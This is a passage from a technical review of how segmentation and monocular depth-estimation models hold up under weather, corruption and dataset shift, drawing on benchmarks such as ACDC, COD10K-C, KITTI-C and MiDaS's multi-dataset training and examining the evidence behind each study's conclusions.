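|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| RefineNet | ACDC | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

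Night is the hardest condition for all three models. Training on ACDC reverses their ranking, and HRNet goes from the worst when trained only on Cityscapes to the best when trained on ACDC. When trained only on Cityscapes, HRNet scores 80.4% on Cityscapes and 45 points lower on ACDC.

Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet is powerful enough to overfit to Cityscapes. To test this, they trained it on Cityscapes and ACDC together. It scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, about as good as or better than the versions trained on each dataset alone. Evidently one network can learn to segment both kinds of image, and adding adverse images to its training doesn't lower its accuracy in good weather. The result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as HRNet relying on fine detail that fog and darkness remove.

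These scores date from 2021. More recently, Leta and colleagues reached 75.07% on the full test set by adding a fog-trained guidance branch to PIDNet, a small network. This only matches HRNet's score, but the model is much smaller and runs in real time on vehicle hardware.

### How much of the loss is weather?

ACDC differs from Cityscapes in country and camera as well as weather. Its images come from a GoPro, which sat behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow. A further experiment gives some idea of how much these differences matter. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ on one condition at a time and tested it on all four.

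| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

In rain, the Cityscapes model scores 50.0% and the rain model 73.5%, a gap of 23.5 points. The fog model closes 13.5 points of this gap without training on any rainy images. Fog and rain both reduce contrast, which may explain part of the gain, but the fog model has also trained on Swiss roads and on images from the same camera. Attributing the whole drop from Cityscapes to ACDC to the weather would therefore be wrong.

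A model trained on night images does better in other conditions than models trained on those conditions do at night. The night model reaches 58.5% in fog, while the fog model reaches 40.7% at night.

The four conditions also cause different mistakes. In snow, models confuse road and pavement because both are white, and the snow model's IoU for pavement is 70.9%, the lowest of the four. Fog hides small, distant things, so the fog model's IoU for people is only 53.5%, compared with 78.2% for the snow model. At night, IoU for trucks is 8.3%, compared with 61.7% or more in the other conditions. A single class can account for a noticeable part of the difference between conditions. Each class makes up a nineteenth of mIoU, so raising truck IoU at night to 65% would lift the night score from 59.2% to about 62%.

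It would help a vehicle if its model could at least flag unreadable regions. ACDC can be used to test this because it counts a pixel as unreadable if its label changed between the two annotation stages. The score rewards low confidence on those pixels and high confidence elsewhere. Sakaridis and colleagues found that DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0% when every prediction was treated as certain, but only 67.8% when they used the network's own confidence. Using the annotators' map of unreadable pixels instead raised the score to 73.3% overall, and by 8 points at night.

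### When two datasets disagree about the labels

ACDC uses the same class list as Cityscapes, but many datasets use different ones. Suppose a model was trained on a dataset that labels everybody "person", and the test dataset separates people on foot ("person") from people on bicycles ("rider"). A test image contains 20,000 pixels of road, 6,000 of pedestrians and 2,000 of cyclists. The model outlines everything perfectly and labels all 8,000 pixels of people "person".

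The model's IoU for road is 1. For person it is 6,000 / (6,000 + 2,000), or 0.75, because the model labels the 2,000 cyclist pixels as person and these count as false positives. For rider it is 0, so mIoU over the three classes is 0.58. If the testers merged person and rider into one class, the same prediction would score 1. The errors come from the mismatch between the training and test labels, so more training on the old labels wouldn't help.

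Testers can merge classes, as in the example, but then they can no longer measure whether a model distinguishes pedestrians from cyclists, which matters for driving. Relabelling the data preserves that distinction but takes more work. For MSeg, released in 2020, John Lambert and colleagues combined several existing datasets under one class list. Where a broad class in one dataset covered several classes in the new list, annotators relabelled the objects one by one. In the example, they would have marked the cyclists in the "person" regions before training.

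Models that take class names as text often fail on classes such as "rider", even though a user can ask for them by name. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) compares models trained on 7 of the 19 Cityscapes classes and tested on all 19 in ACDC's images. One of them, SAN, had an IoU of 49.8% for person and 0.1% for rider. This could happen if SAN labels riders as people, although these two scores alone can't confirm it.

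CLIPSelf, a stronger method in the same comparison, had a mean IoU of 42.6%. It averaged 68% on road, pavement, building, vegetation, sky, person and car, which appear to be the seven training classes, and 28% on the other twelve. Those twelve are harder even with full training on ACDC, where DeepLabv3+ averages 86% on the seven and 61% on the twelve. The gap is 25 points for DeepLabv3+ and 41 for CLIPSelf, so the missing training labels probably lowered CLIPSelf's average on the unfamiliar classes by roughly 16 points.

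### From a video game to real streets

Labelling a street scene by hand takes hours, whereas a game engine can supply labels automatically. GTA5 is a dataset of street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with labels that match the Cityscapes classes. Researchers commonly train a model on GTA5 alone, then measure its mIoU on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs from around the world. Because the three real datasets share the scored classes, most of the drop in mIoU should come from differences in appearance: rendered surfaces and lighting, different cameras, and streets unlike those in the game. Using three real datasets also guards against favouring methods that happen to suit Cityscapes.

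An easier version of the task, domain adaptation, lets the model also train on unlabelled images from the target dataset. Researchers developed many such methods for adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes and reported large gains. Sakaridis and colleagues applied eight of them, with their default settings, to adapting from Cityscapes to ACDC. The unadapted network scored 38.0%. Six methods lowered this score, one raised it to 39.0%, and FDA raised it to 45.7%.

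Training the same network on just 100 labelled ACDC images gave 47.1%, and training it on all 1,600 gave 55.3%. The methods' success at adapting from video-game images to sunny German streets therefore didn't carry over to the more practical problem of adapting from sunny streets to foggy ones. The default settings may have put the methods at a disadvantage, since their developers had tuned those settings for the video-game task.

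### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 are vision models from Meta that learned general image features from huge collections of unlabelled images. Developers add a segmentation part to them. These features seem to help models adapt to bad weather, perhaps because they come from so many kinds of image. *ICM* (2026) replaces the backbone of an earlier adaptation method, MIC, with DINOv3 for adaptation from Cityscapes to ACDC. This change alone gave a much stronger starting point. With a new training technique added, the model beat all earlier methods in the comparison by more than 1.9 points and came first or second in 14 of the 19 classes. Much of the recent progress on this task may come from the backbone.

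Pretraining doesn't guarantee a better model. *U-SEG* (2026) builds on DINOv2's excellent results in the BRAVO challenge, a competition on robust segmentation that includes bad weather. But in its experiments on Cityscapes, DINOv2 did worse than ResNet-50, a far older backbone. Longer training, different starting points and freezing most of the network didn't close the gap. On ADE20K, even a smaller DINOv2 beat ResNet-50 easily. The researchers blame the lack of variety in Cityscapes, which would mean that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset wastes much of what the pretrained model offers. One group's failed attempts are weak evidence about DINOv2, but they show that the benefit of pretraining depends on the training recipe.

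Pretrained models that have not been trained on a dataset's own class list still score far below models that have. *DINOde* (2026) matches DINOv3's image features with class names and reaches 91.6% on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, 46.2% on Cityscapes and 25.9% on ADE20K. In Kamann and Rother's study, DeepLabv3+ reached 78.6% on Cityscapes and 42.5% on ADE20K after training on each. Newer backbones help. Talk2DINO, an earlier method of the same kind as DINOde, scored 35.8% on Cityscapes with DINOv2 and 40.8% with DINOv3. All these scores are on clean images, so they measure transfer to new datasets but not robustness to corruption.

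### Segment Anything under corruption

Unlike the models above, Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes a user's click on an object or a box drawn around it, and returns the object's outline without naming it. SAM 3 also accepts a short text, such as "building", and finds every region that matches. A corruption can therefore make the outline inaccurate, or cause the model to accurately outline the wrong thing.

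*ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several SAM 3 methods on eight datasets of aerial and satellite images. It applied six corruptions (Gaussian noise, motion blur, reduced resolution, fog, shadow and stripes), each at one strength. The table gives mIoU averaged over the datasets and, for corrupted images, over the corruptions as well. RSCLIP and VIP use older pretrained models instead of SAM 3.

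| Method | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ROSE-SAM3 | 57.3 | 54.7 |
| SegEarth-OV3 | 53.8 | 51.8 |
| ActiveSAM | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| RSCLIP | 40.0 | 35.7 |
| VIP | 35.5 | 32.9 |

ROSE-SAM3 and SegEarth-OV3 keep about 95% and 96% of their clean scores. They look very robust next to the street-scene models, but the corruptions may be milder. Of the six corruptions, noise again lowers scores the most, to 52.4% for ROSE-SAM3 and 48.4% for SegEarth-OV3.

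ActiveSAM scores higher on corrupted images than on clean ones for all six corruptions. Random noise and blur shouldn't improve a model's average score across eight datasets, so the clean and corrupted tests may have differed in some setting. Comparing methods on the same corrupted images is therefore safer than comparing how much each one's score drops from clean images.

The choice of words mattered far more than the corruptions did, and a user of a text-prompted model could easily lose more accuracy to a poorly chosen description than to fog. ROSE-SAM3 adds descriptions to each class name after checking, on unlabelled images from the target dataset, that they don't disturb what the model already finds with the basic names. When Song and colleagues removed the rule that protects the basic names, mIoU on clean drone images from UDD5 fell from 73.7% to 29.7%. On clean images from two other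 datasets, it fell by 14 points and by less than 1.

### Camouflaged animals

Some objects, such as a moth on bark or a seahorse among coral, are hard to segment even in a perfect photograph. If a model relies on faint edges to find them, a little blur should make it much less accurate. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tests this by applying eight corruptions at five severities to the 2,026 test images of COD10K, a dataset of camouflaged objects, for a total of 81,040 test pairs.

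The main score is the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted region P with the true region G:

$$Dice = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

Like IoU, the Dice score runs from 0 to 1, but it is higher than IoU when the overlap is partial. If a model marks 90 pixels, the object covers 100, and 80 pixels overlap, IoU is 80/110, or 0.73, and Dice is 160/190, or 0.84.

Three of the four models are existing ones with their public weights. The fourth, RobustCODLite, is Sayem's own.

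| Model | Clean | Fog | JPEG | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Mean of 40 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| ZoomNet | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.531 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| PFNet | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.611 | 0.477 | 0.530 | 0.573 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.626 | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.632 |

Blur and noise do the most damage, and fog does almost none. But the fog is very light. It blends the image with plain white and leaves 56% of the contrast at the highest severity, whereas the mildest fog in ImageNet-C leaves about 40%. The strongest JPEG setting, quality 20, is also mild, falling between the two mildest in ImageNet-C. Sayem concludes that changes in brightness and contrast matter little for camouflaged objects, but the result could well be different with heavier fog.

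RobustCODLite keeps 92.3% of its clean score on corrupted images, compared with 87.7% for SINet-v2, 84.8% for ZoomNet and 84.1% for PFNet. It had an advantage because Sayem trained it on all eight of the benchmark's corruptions at the first four severities, while the other three models had no such training. When he left the corrupted images out of its training, its mean score fell from 0.632 to 0.591 and its retention fell to 86.5%, slightly below that of SINet-v2. Even with this training data, RobustCODLite has a lower average score on corrupted images than SINet-v2. It is clearly the better choice only for motion blur and rain. Its lead on motion blur grows with severity, and at the highest level it scores 0.562 against 0.439.

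## What do corruptions do to depth estimation?

Kong and colleagues tested the depth models of 2023 on 18 corruptions, in three groups of six. Snow and noise did the most damage, as they do in segmentation.

- Weather and lighting: brightness, darkness, fog, frost, snow and low contrast.
- Sensor failure and movement: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur, elastic transformation, and colour quantization, which reduces the number of colours.
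- Data processing: Gaussian, impulse, shot and ISO noise, pixelation and JPEG compression.

KITTI-C contains 62,730 test images, made by applying all 18 corruptions at five severities to 697 street images. NYUDepth2-C uses 15 of them, leaving out fog, frost and snow, at four severities on 654 indoor images. KITTI-S contains the street images redrawn in 12 artistic styles, such as watercolour and stained glass, which changes the texture of every surface but keeps the layout of the scene.

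All 18 corruptions are 2D. Fifteen come from ImageNet-C, and the other three (darkness, colour quantization and ISO noise) come from the one family in Kar and colleagues' 3D suite that doesn't use scene geometry.

Kong and colleagues tested 42 models, 32 on street scenes and 10 on indoor scenes, all trained on clean KITTI or NYU images. The outdoor models are self-supervised, so they learn without measured depths. Training uses the predicted depth to reconstruct one video frame from another, or one image of a stereo pair from the other, and the model learns to reduce the difference between the reconstruction and the real image. The indoor models learn from depths recorded by a sensor.

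### What hurt the 2023 models most?

MonoDepth2, the outdoor baseline, has a depth estimation error (DEE) of 0.119 on clean images and 0.511 in snow. A DEE of 0.511 could mean an average relative error of 40% with only 38% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The DEE is between 0.340 and 0.389 for the four kinds of noise, 0.280 for darkness, and between 0.201 and 0.244 for the four blurs. Several corruptions do little harm, including fog (0.155), pixelation (0.145) and elastic transformation (0.129).

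The table shows the average DEE for each group. MonoDepth2 has an mCE of 100 by definition.

| Model | Clean | Weather and lighting | Sensor and movement | Data processing | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2, ResNet-18 | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0.204 | 0.307 | 100.00 |
| MonoDepth2, ResNet-50 | 0.117 | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.329 | 113.43 |
| RA-Depth | 0.096 | 0.229 | 0.293 | 0.342 | 112.73 |
| DIFFNet | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.267 | 0.237 | 94.96 |
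| MonoViT | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.165 | 0.247 | 79.33 |
| MonoViT, high resolution | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.150 | 0.234 | 74.95 |

Some large failures don't show up even in these group averages. DIFFNet is better than MonoDepth2 in darkness, frost and snow, but its error under defocus blur is 0.513, five times its error on clean images.

Noise is also the main problem indoors. The error of AdaBins, a depth model, with a ResNet-50 backbone rises from 0.158 on clean images to 0.458 under Gaussian noise and 0.519 under impulse noise. The error of DPT, a transformer model, rises less, from 0.136 to 0.200 under Gaussian noise and 0.213 under impulse noise.

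The artistic styles in KITTI-S cause larger depth errors than the average corruption in KITTI-C. MonoDepth2's mean error rises from 0.256 on KITTI-C to 0.365 on KITTI-S, and MonoViT's rises from 0.197 to 0.238. Kong and colleagues suspect the cause is the loss of the usual texture of objects such as cars and buildings. The error also depends heavily on the style. MonoDepth2's error is 0.566 for stained glass, which may add false outlines, but only 0.259 for children's drawings.

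### How a corruption changes apparent distance

Several cues link appearance to distance, and simple geometry shows how a corruption could mislead a model that relies on them. (No experiment here isolates how much a given model uses each cue.)

One cue is where an object touches the ground. For a level camera at height h above a flat road, a point on the road at distance Z appears y pixels below the horizon, so

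$$Z = \frac{fh}{y}$$

With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.65 metres above the road, the wheels of a car 10 metres away touch the road 115.5 pixels below the horizon, and those of a car 40 metres away touch it 28.9 pixels below. If blur hides the exact point of contact and the model places it 6 pixels too high, the estimated distance of the nearby car rises only to 10.5 metres, but that of the distant car rises to 50.5 metres, which is enough to fail the δ1 test.

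Texture is another depth cue. Gravel looks finer as the road recedes, with 2 cm grains spanning 2.8 pixels at 5 metres and 0.7 pixels at 20 metres. Noise adds grain one pixel wide everywhere, and a model that treated it as this gravel would place every surface 14 metres away. Pixelation removes fine texture but barely affects MonoDepth2, so false texture seems to do more harm than missing texture. Snow also adds false detail, and *WeatherDepth* (2023) describes snowflakes and snow on the ground as erroneous depth cues.

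Fog reduces the contrast of an object at distance z by a factor of e^(−βz). Suppose a model has learned from slightly hazy days with β = 0.003 per metre. In fog with β = 0.03, a car 10 metres away has the contrast that the model associates with 100 metres. Perspective and the car's size still indicate 10 metres, so a model that combines these cues with contrast should make a smaller error. KITTI-C can't test for this mistake because its fog doesn't depend on distance. MonoDepth2's low error in that fog is therefore weak evidence that it would cope with real fog.

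Corrupted images still contain a lot of usable information. In the RoboDepth Challenge, a contest on such images, the best outdoor entry had an absolute relative error (AbsRel) of 0.121, compared with 0.221 for MonoDepth2.

### Is the more accurate model also more robust?

Among the outdoor models that Kong and colleagues tested, those that do better on clean images tend to be more robust. Clean DEE and mCE have a correlation of 0.73 across 31 models (one of the 32 published rows repeats another). Kong and colleagues describe the relation between clean error and robustness as flat or even inverse, which is a stronger claim than their scores support.

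However, seven models at the extremes produce most of that correlation. Three are versions of MonoViT, which do well on both measures, and four were not pretrained on ImageNet and do badly on both. Among the other 24 models, the correlation is only 0.21. Clean scores are therefore useful for identifying very good and very bad models but are little help in choosing between ordinary ones. For example, RA-Depth is clearly more accurate than MonoDepth2 on clean images but has a worse mCE.

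In some pairs of models, the one with the higher clean error has the lower error under corruption. Indoors, DPT has a higher clean error than the AdaBins baseline (0.136 compared with about 0.11) but a lower average error under corruption (0.177 compared with 0.238). DPT's mCE is 83.22.

### What was controlled, and what only correlated?

Kong and colleagues draw conclusions about architecture, pretraining, resolution and training data. Some of these come from comparing versions of one model, which is more informative than comparing unrelated models. The indoor and outdoor scores below use different baselines, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

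| Change | Model | mCE before | mCE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove ImageNet pretraining | MonoDepth2 | 100.00 | 119.75 |
| Pretrain on about 22,000 classes instead of 1,000 | DepthFormer (indoor) | 106.34 | 63.47 |
| Replace ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 | MonoDepth2 | 100.00 | 113.43 |
| Replace ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 | DynaDepth | 110.38 | 119.99 |
| Replace EfficientNet-B5 with ResNet-50 | AdaBins (indoor) | 100.00 | 134.69 |
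| Train on stereo pairs instead of video | MonoDepth2 | 100.00 | 117.69 |
| Train on both instead of video | MonoDepth2 | 100.00 | 124.31 |
| Train on both instead of video | MonoViT | 79.33 | 75.39 |
| Raise the resolution | MonoDepth2 (stereo) | 117.69 | 111.46 |
| Raise the resolution | MonoViT | 79.33 | 74.95 |
| Raise the resolution | DepthHints (stereo) | 111.41 | 112.02 |

The evidence that pretraining improves robustness is fairly strong. Without pretraining, MonoDepth2's error doubles in fog, from 0.155 to 0.311, and more than doubles at low contrast, from 0.187 to 0.416. But its error falls in snow, from 0.511 to 0.399, and slightly under motion blur. Kong and colleagues suggest that ImageNet pretraining makes convolutional models rely more on shape than texture. If so, the two versions should differ on KITTI-S, but their errors there are similar, 0.365 with pretraining and 0.378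 without.

Training on stereo pairs makes MonoDepth2 less robust, mainly against noise. Its error under Gaussian noise is 0.384 after training on video, 0.492 after training on stereo pairs and 0.577 after training on both. Kong and colleagues think the stereo versions depend more on consistency between the left and right images, which corruption can destroy. That explanation is incomplete, because MonoDepth2 takes only one image as input at test time, however it was trained. MonoViT became more robust with stereo pairs, so the effect doesn't hold for every model.

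Higher resolution helps against noise. For MonoDepth2 trained on stereo pairs, it lowers the average DEE in the data-processing group from 0.383 to 0.285.

However, the same model's errors under blur rise from 0.390 to 0.432 for defocus and from 0.209 to 0.246 for zoom. The comparison also isn't fully controlled, because the high-resolution models take larger test images, on which the same corruption setting may not be equally severe.

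Kong and colleagues found that larger models tend to be less robust. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 reduced robustness in both comparisons, but the four sizes of another model, Lite-Mono, do not follow this trend. From smallest to largest, their mean corruption errors (mCEs, where lower is better) are 92.92, 100.34, 93.16 and 90.75.

The evidence that transformers are more robust is mostly correlational. MonoViT and DPT use them and do well, but they differ from the convolutional models in many other ways. DepthFormer, also a transformer, has a slightly worse mCE than the convolutional AdaBins when it uses the smaller pretraining set. The evidence comparing self-supervised and supervised models is weaker still, because all the self-supervised models were tested outdoors and all the supervised ones indoors.

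### What the 2D tests missed

Kar and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of architecture. They trained models to predict depth and surface normals, which are the directions that surfaces face. Normals depend on how depth changes from one pixel to the next.

For surface normals, they compared a convolutional network (UNet) with DPT, both trained on the same data, then trained DPT on Omnidata, a larger and more varied dataset. The errors are mean absolute differences from the true normals, multiplied by 100.

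| Model | Training data | 2D corruptions | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Taskonomy | 8.15 | 7.08 |
| DPT | Taskonomy | 7.47 | 6.89 |
| DPT | Omnidata | 6.43 | 6.13 |

Switching to the transformer lowered the error on 3D corruptions by 3%, and switching to the varied data lowered it by another 11%. The training settings changed along with the data, but the result suggests that varied data explain more of the robustness of models like DPT than the transformer design does.

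All the models were sensitive to the 3D effects, and Kar and colleagues single out shadows and blur from a camera moving forwards. A shadow creates a sharp edge where the depth doesn't change. Forward motion smears each point away from the centre of the image, and points nearer the camera smear more. If the camera moves 10 cm during the exposure, a point 200 pixels from the centre smears by about 10 pixels at a distance of 2 metres and by 1 pixel at 20 metres. The zoom blur in KITTI-C smears both points by the same amount.

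Changes in viewpoint also caused errors, especially for models trained on Taskonomy alone. The road formula above may explain why. Tilting the camera by one degree shifts the image by about 12 pixels. If a model relies on a fixed horizon, it will estimate the distance to a car 40 metres away as either 28 or 69 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. RoboDepth's corruptions leave the viewpoint unchanged, so they can't reveal this weakness. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) also varies the camera, along with lighting, materials and object positions, in computer-generated scenes.

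Training against 2D corruptions lowered DPT's error in predicting surface normals by 10% on 2D corruptions but by only 3% on 3D corruptions. For depth, too, Kar and colleagues found that existing robustness methods helped somewhat but left errors far above those on clean images.

### Does the 2023 ranking still hold?

Many current depth models work on datasets they were not trained on. Depth Anything learned from a huge collection of mostly unlabelled photographs. Apple designed Depth Pro to produce sharp outlines and distances in metres. Marigold and Lotus-D adapt Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.

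*OpenDepth* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several such models on four of KITTI-C's corruptions. It reports AbsRel and δ1, from which the DEE in the table is calculated. The first three rows of the table are from Kong and colleagues' tests.

| Model | Darkness | Snow | Motion blur | Gaussian noise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 0.216 | 0.384 | 0.348 |
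| MonoViT, high resolution | 0.238 | 0.269 | 0.145 | 0.302 | 0.239 |
| DynaDepth, ResNet-18 | 0.289 | 0.509 | 0.305 | 0.379 | 0.371 |
| DynaDepth, retested | 0.206 | 0.473 | 0.313 | 0.387 | 0.344 |
| Depth Pro | 0.176 | 0.256 | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.144 | 0.186 | 0.150 |
| OpenDepth | 0.144 | 0.124 | 0.133 | 0.164 | 0.141 |

The two sets of tests probably differ in how they align predictions with the true depth. Models trained on video predict depth only up to an unknown scale, so standard KITTI scoring rescales each of their predictions to match the true depth. Zhang and colleagues aligned each prediction in terms of disparity, which usually means fitting a shift as well as a scale and can remove more error. DynaDepth appears in both sets and gives a rough idea of the effect. Its mean error in the newer test is 7% lower than the ResNet-18 version's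 in the older one. Depth Anything V2's mean error is 37% lower than high-resolution MonoViT's, so the difference in alignment probably doesn't explain most of its lead, although it may help some models more than others.

The 2023 ranking of models is out of date. MonoViT was far ahead of its competitors, but a small version of Depth Anything V2, without training on KITTI, now does much better than MonoViT in darkness, snow and noise, and about as well under motion blur. The ranking of corruptions has also changed. Snow was the worst corruption for MonoDepth2 but is the mildest of these four for Depth Anything V2. DynaDepth still has a high error in snow in the newer test, so the snow there isn't much easier.

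Clean accuracy remains an unreliable guide. On clean KITTI images, Depth Pro has a DEE of 0.061 and Depth Anything V2 has 0.075, but Depth Pro does worse on all four corruptions. (Zhang and colleagues list Depth Pro with a small encoder, whereas its public version uses a large one, so its scores need some caution.)

Depth Anything V2's average error under these corruptions is still twice its error on clean images. Other studies also find that such models do better than older ones but still lose accuracy. In *Adapting Depth Anything to Adverse Imaging Conditions with Events* (2026), general-purpose depth models beat specialised ones on degraded street images but still distorted the scene under extreme lighting and motion blur. *Enhancing Generalization of Depth Estimation Foundation Model via Weakly-Supervised Adaptation with Regularization* (2025) reports a significant drop in performance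 under corruption, sensor failure and bad weather.

### Night, rain and fog

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on real night scenes from the driving datasets nuScenes and RobotCar, and on real images of rain, cloud and fog from DrivingStereo. The table shows AbsRel in percent, where lower is better. Depth Anything-AC is a version of Depth Anything V2 with extra training for bad conditions, and FE2E adapts an image-editing model.

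| Model | Clean KITTI | Night, nuScenes | Night, RobotCar | Rain | Cloud | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 6.8 | 21.8 | 23.7 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 23.9 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.3 |
| Depth Anything-AC | 8.3 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| Marigold v1.1 | 9.9 | 32.2 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 13.4 |
| Lotus-D | 8.8 | 22.1 | 24.4 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
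| FE2E | 6.6 | 21.9 | 24.1 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 10.0 |
| OpenDepth | 6.3 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 9.7 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

Night is the hardest condition for every model. The datasets also differ in camera and location, so darkness may not account for the whole increase in error over clean KITTI. A comparison within nuScenes removes some of these differences. *Synthetic-to-Real Self-supervised Robust Depth Estimation via Learning with Motion and Structure Priors* (2025) reports an AbsRel for MonoDepth2 of 13.3% by day, 15.7% in rain and 24.2% at night, so night raises the error by about 80% and rain by 18%.

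That 24.2% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. Robust-depth, an older model that both studies tested on nuScenes at night, scores 21.0% in one and 26.0% in the other. Different training data or test procedures could explain the gap.

Oddly, every model in the table does better in fog than under cloud. *WeatherDepth* notes that the fog in DrivingStereo is relatively light, and the foggy and cloudy images show different scenes. There are only 500 foggy images (*Learning Depth from Past Selves*, 2025), so the choice of streets could easily affect the scores more than the fog does. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the models would do in dense fog. The ground-truth depths can also be unreliable in bad weather, since they usually come from laser scanners. *MetricAnything* (2026) mentions erroneous depth inputs on test drives in rain and fog.

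The diffusion-based models have no consistent advantage or disadvantage. At night, Marigold's δ1 is far below Depth Anything V2's on nuScenes (49.2% against 72.5%) but higher on RobotCar (60.2% against 51.8%).

OpenDepth's lead is largest at night, but its training partly prepared it for this. Zhang and colleagues built it on an image-editing model, and every corrupted image in its training was dark and noisy. Before this robustness training, its AbsRel on nuScenes at night was 18.0%, already slightly better than Depth Anything V2's 20.0%, and the training lowered it to 14.5%. No independent group has confirmed this ranking, and one result in the comparison looks wrong. MoGe, another general-purpose depth model, has an AbsRel of 24.5% under cloud in Zhang and colleagues' test, but only 5.0% on KITTI in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026). Ordinary clouds are unlikely to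 increase error fivefold, so a mismatch in how the predictions were aligned is a more plausible cause.

Newer models outperform some of those in the table on standard benchmarks. *Depth Pro 2* (2026) reports an average rank of 3.6 for its model, compared with 8.4 for Marigold V2 and 13.8 for the original Depth Pro. Zhang and colleagues did not test Depth Pro 2 or Marigold V2, and given the original Depth Pro's results under corruption, these gains may not carry over to snow or darkness.

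## Does depth estimation transfer to new datasets?

A depth model trained on only one dataset usually does badly on others. *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues, 2019) compares its model, MiDaS, with two versions of another network, one trained on KITTI's street scenes and the other on NYU's indoor scenes. The table shows the percentage of pixels that fail the δ1 test, so lower is better.

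| Model | KITTI | NYU |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on KITTI | 7.1 | 40.6 |
| Same network trained on NYU | 61.6 | 8.7 |
| MiDaS, trained on five other datasets | 23.9 | 9.6 |

On indoor images, MiDaS nearly matched the network trained on NYU, an indoor dataset. On street images, it made over three times as many errors as the network trained on KITTI, but far fewer than the one trained on NYU.

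### Why depth datasets are hard to combine

Training on several datasets at once is complicated because their depth labels don't measure the same thing. A Kinect measures depth in metres, but only at short range. A laser scanner reaches much further, but captures only scattered points in moving scenes. Software can reconstruct a famous building from many tourists' photographs, but the result leaves out moving people and doesn't show the building's actual size.

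Of MiDaS's five training datasets, only DIML Indoor (220,000 Kinect images) has depths in metres. MegaDepth (130,000 images) consists of reconstructions with no scale. The other three provide only disparities, with an unknown scale and shift: ReDWeb (3,600 stereo images from the web), WSVD (1.5 million frames of web stereo video) and 75,000 frames from 3D films. The shift arises partly because film editors slide the two views sideways to make objects appear in front of or behind the screen, which adds the same amount to every disparity.

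The camera's focal length also differs between datasets, and it directly affects distance. If an object of height H is h pixels tall in an image with focal length f in pixels, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

A car 1.5 metres tall that covers 105 pixels in height is 10 metres away if the camera's focal length is 700 pixels, and 20 metres away if it is 1,400. The rest of the image doesn't strictly determine which distance is correct. If the street were stretched to twice its depth, with widths and heights unchanged, a camera with twice the focal length would take the same picture. The only clue available to a model is that a car that long is unlikely.

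Even when the focal length is known, a small scene nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image, so to estimate depth in metres, a model also needs something in the image whose size it can recognise.

### How MiDaS sidestepped the problem

MiDaS predicts inverse depth (1/Z) and ignores its scale and shift during training. For a prediction d with M pixels, Ranftl and colleagues compute

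$$t(d) = median(d), \qquad s(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |d_i - t(d)|, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d - t(d)}{s(d)}$$

They normalise the labels in the same way, then train the model to reduce the absolute difference between its predictions and the labels. They also ignore the 20% of pixels with the largest differences in each image, since many of these differences come from errors in the labels.

Transfer depended heavily on the mixture of training datasets. Ranftl and colleagues took a model trained on ReDWeb and continued training it on each of four other datasets separately. This made average performance across six test datasets 10% to 21% worse, and the largest dataset, WSVD, reduced it the most. Training on all five datasets together made it 22% better.

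All six tests were zero-shot, a protocol that is now standard but has a step that is easy to overlook. Before scoring each image, the testers use its true depths to choose the scale and shift that best fit the prediction:

$$(s, t) = \arg\min_{s,t} \sum_{i=1}^{M} (s\,d_i + t - d_i^*)^2$$

Suppose the model predicts 1, 2 and 3 for three pixels whose true inverse depths d* are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 per metre (10, 3.3 and 2 metres away). A scale of 0.2 and a shift of −0.1 turn the predictions into exactly the true values, so AbsRel is 0 and δ1 is 1, even though the model has not predicted any distances in metres. The same predictions would also score perfectly if the points were 100, 33 and 20 metres away, with a scale of 0.02 and a shift of −0.01.

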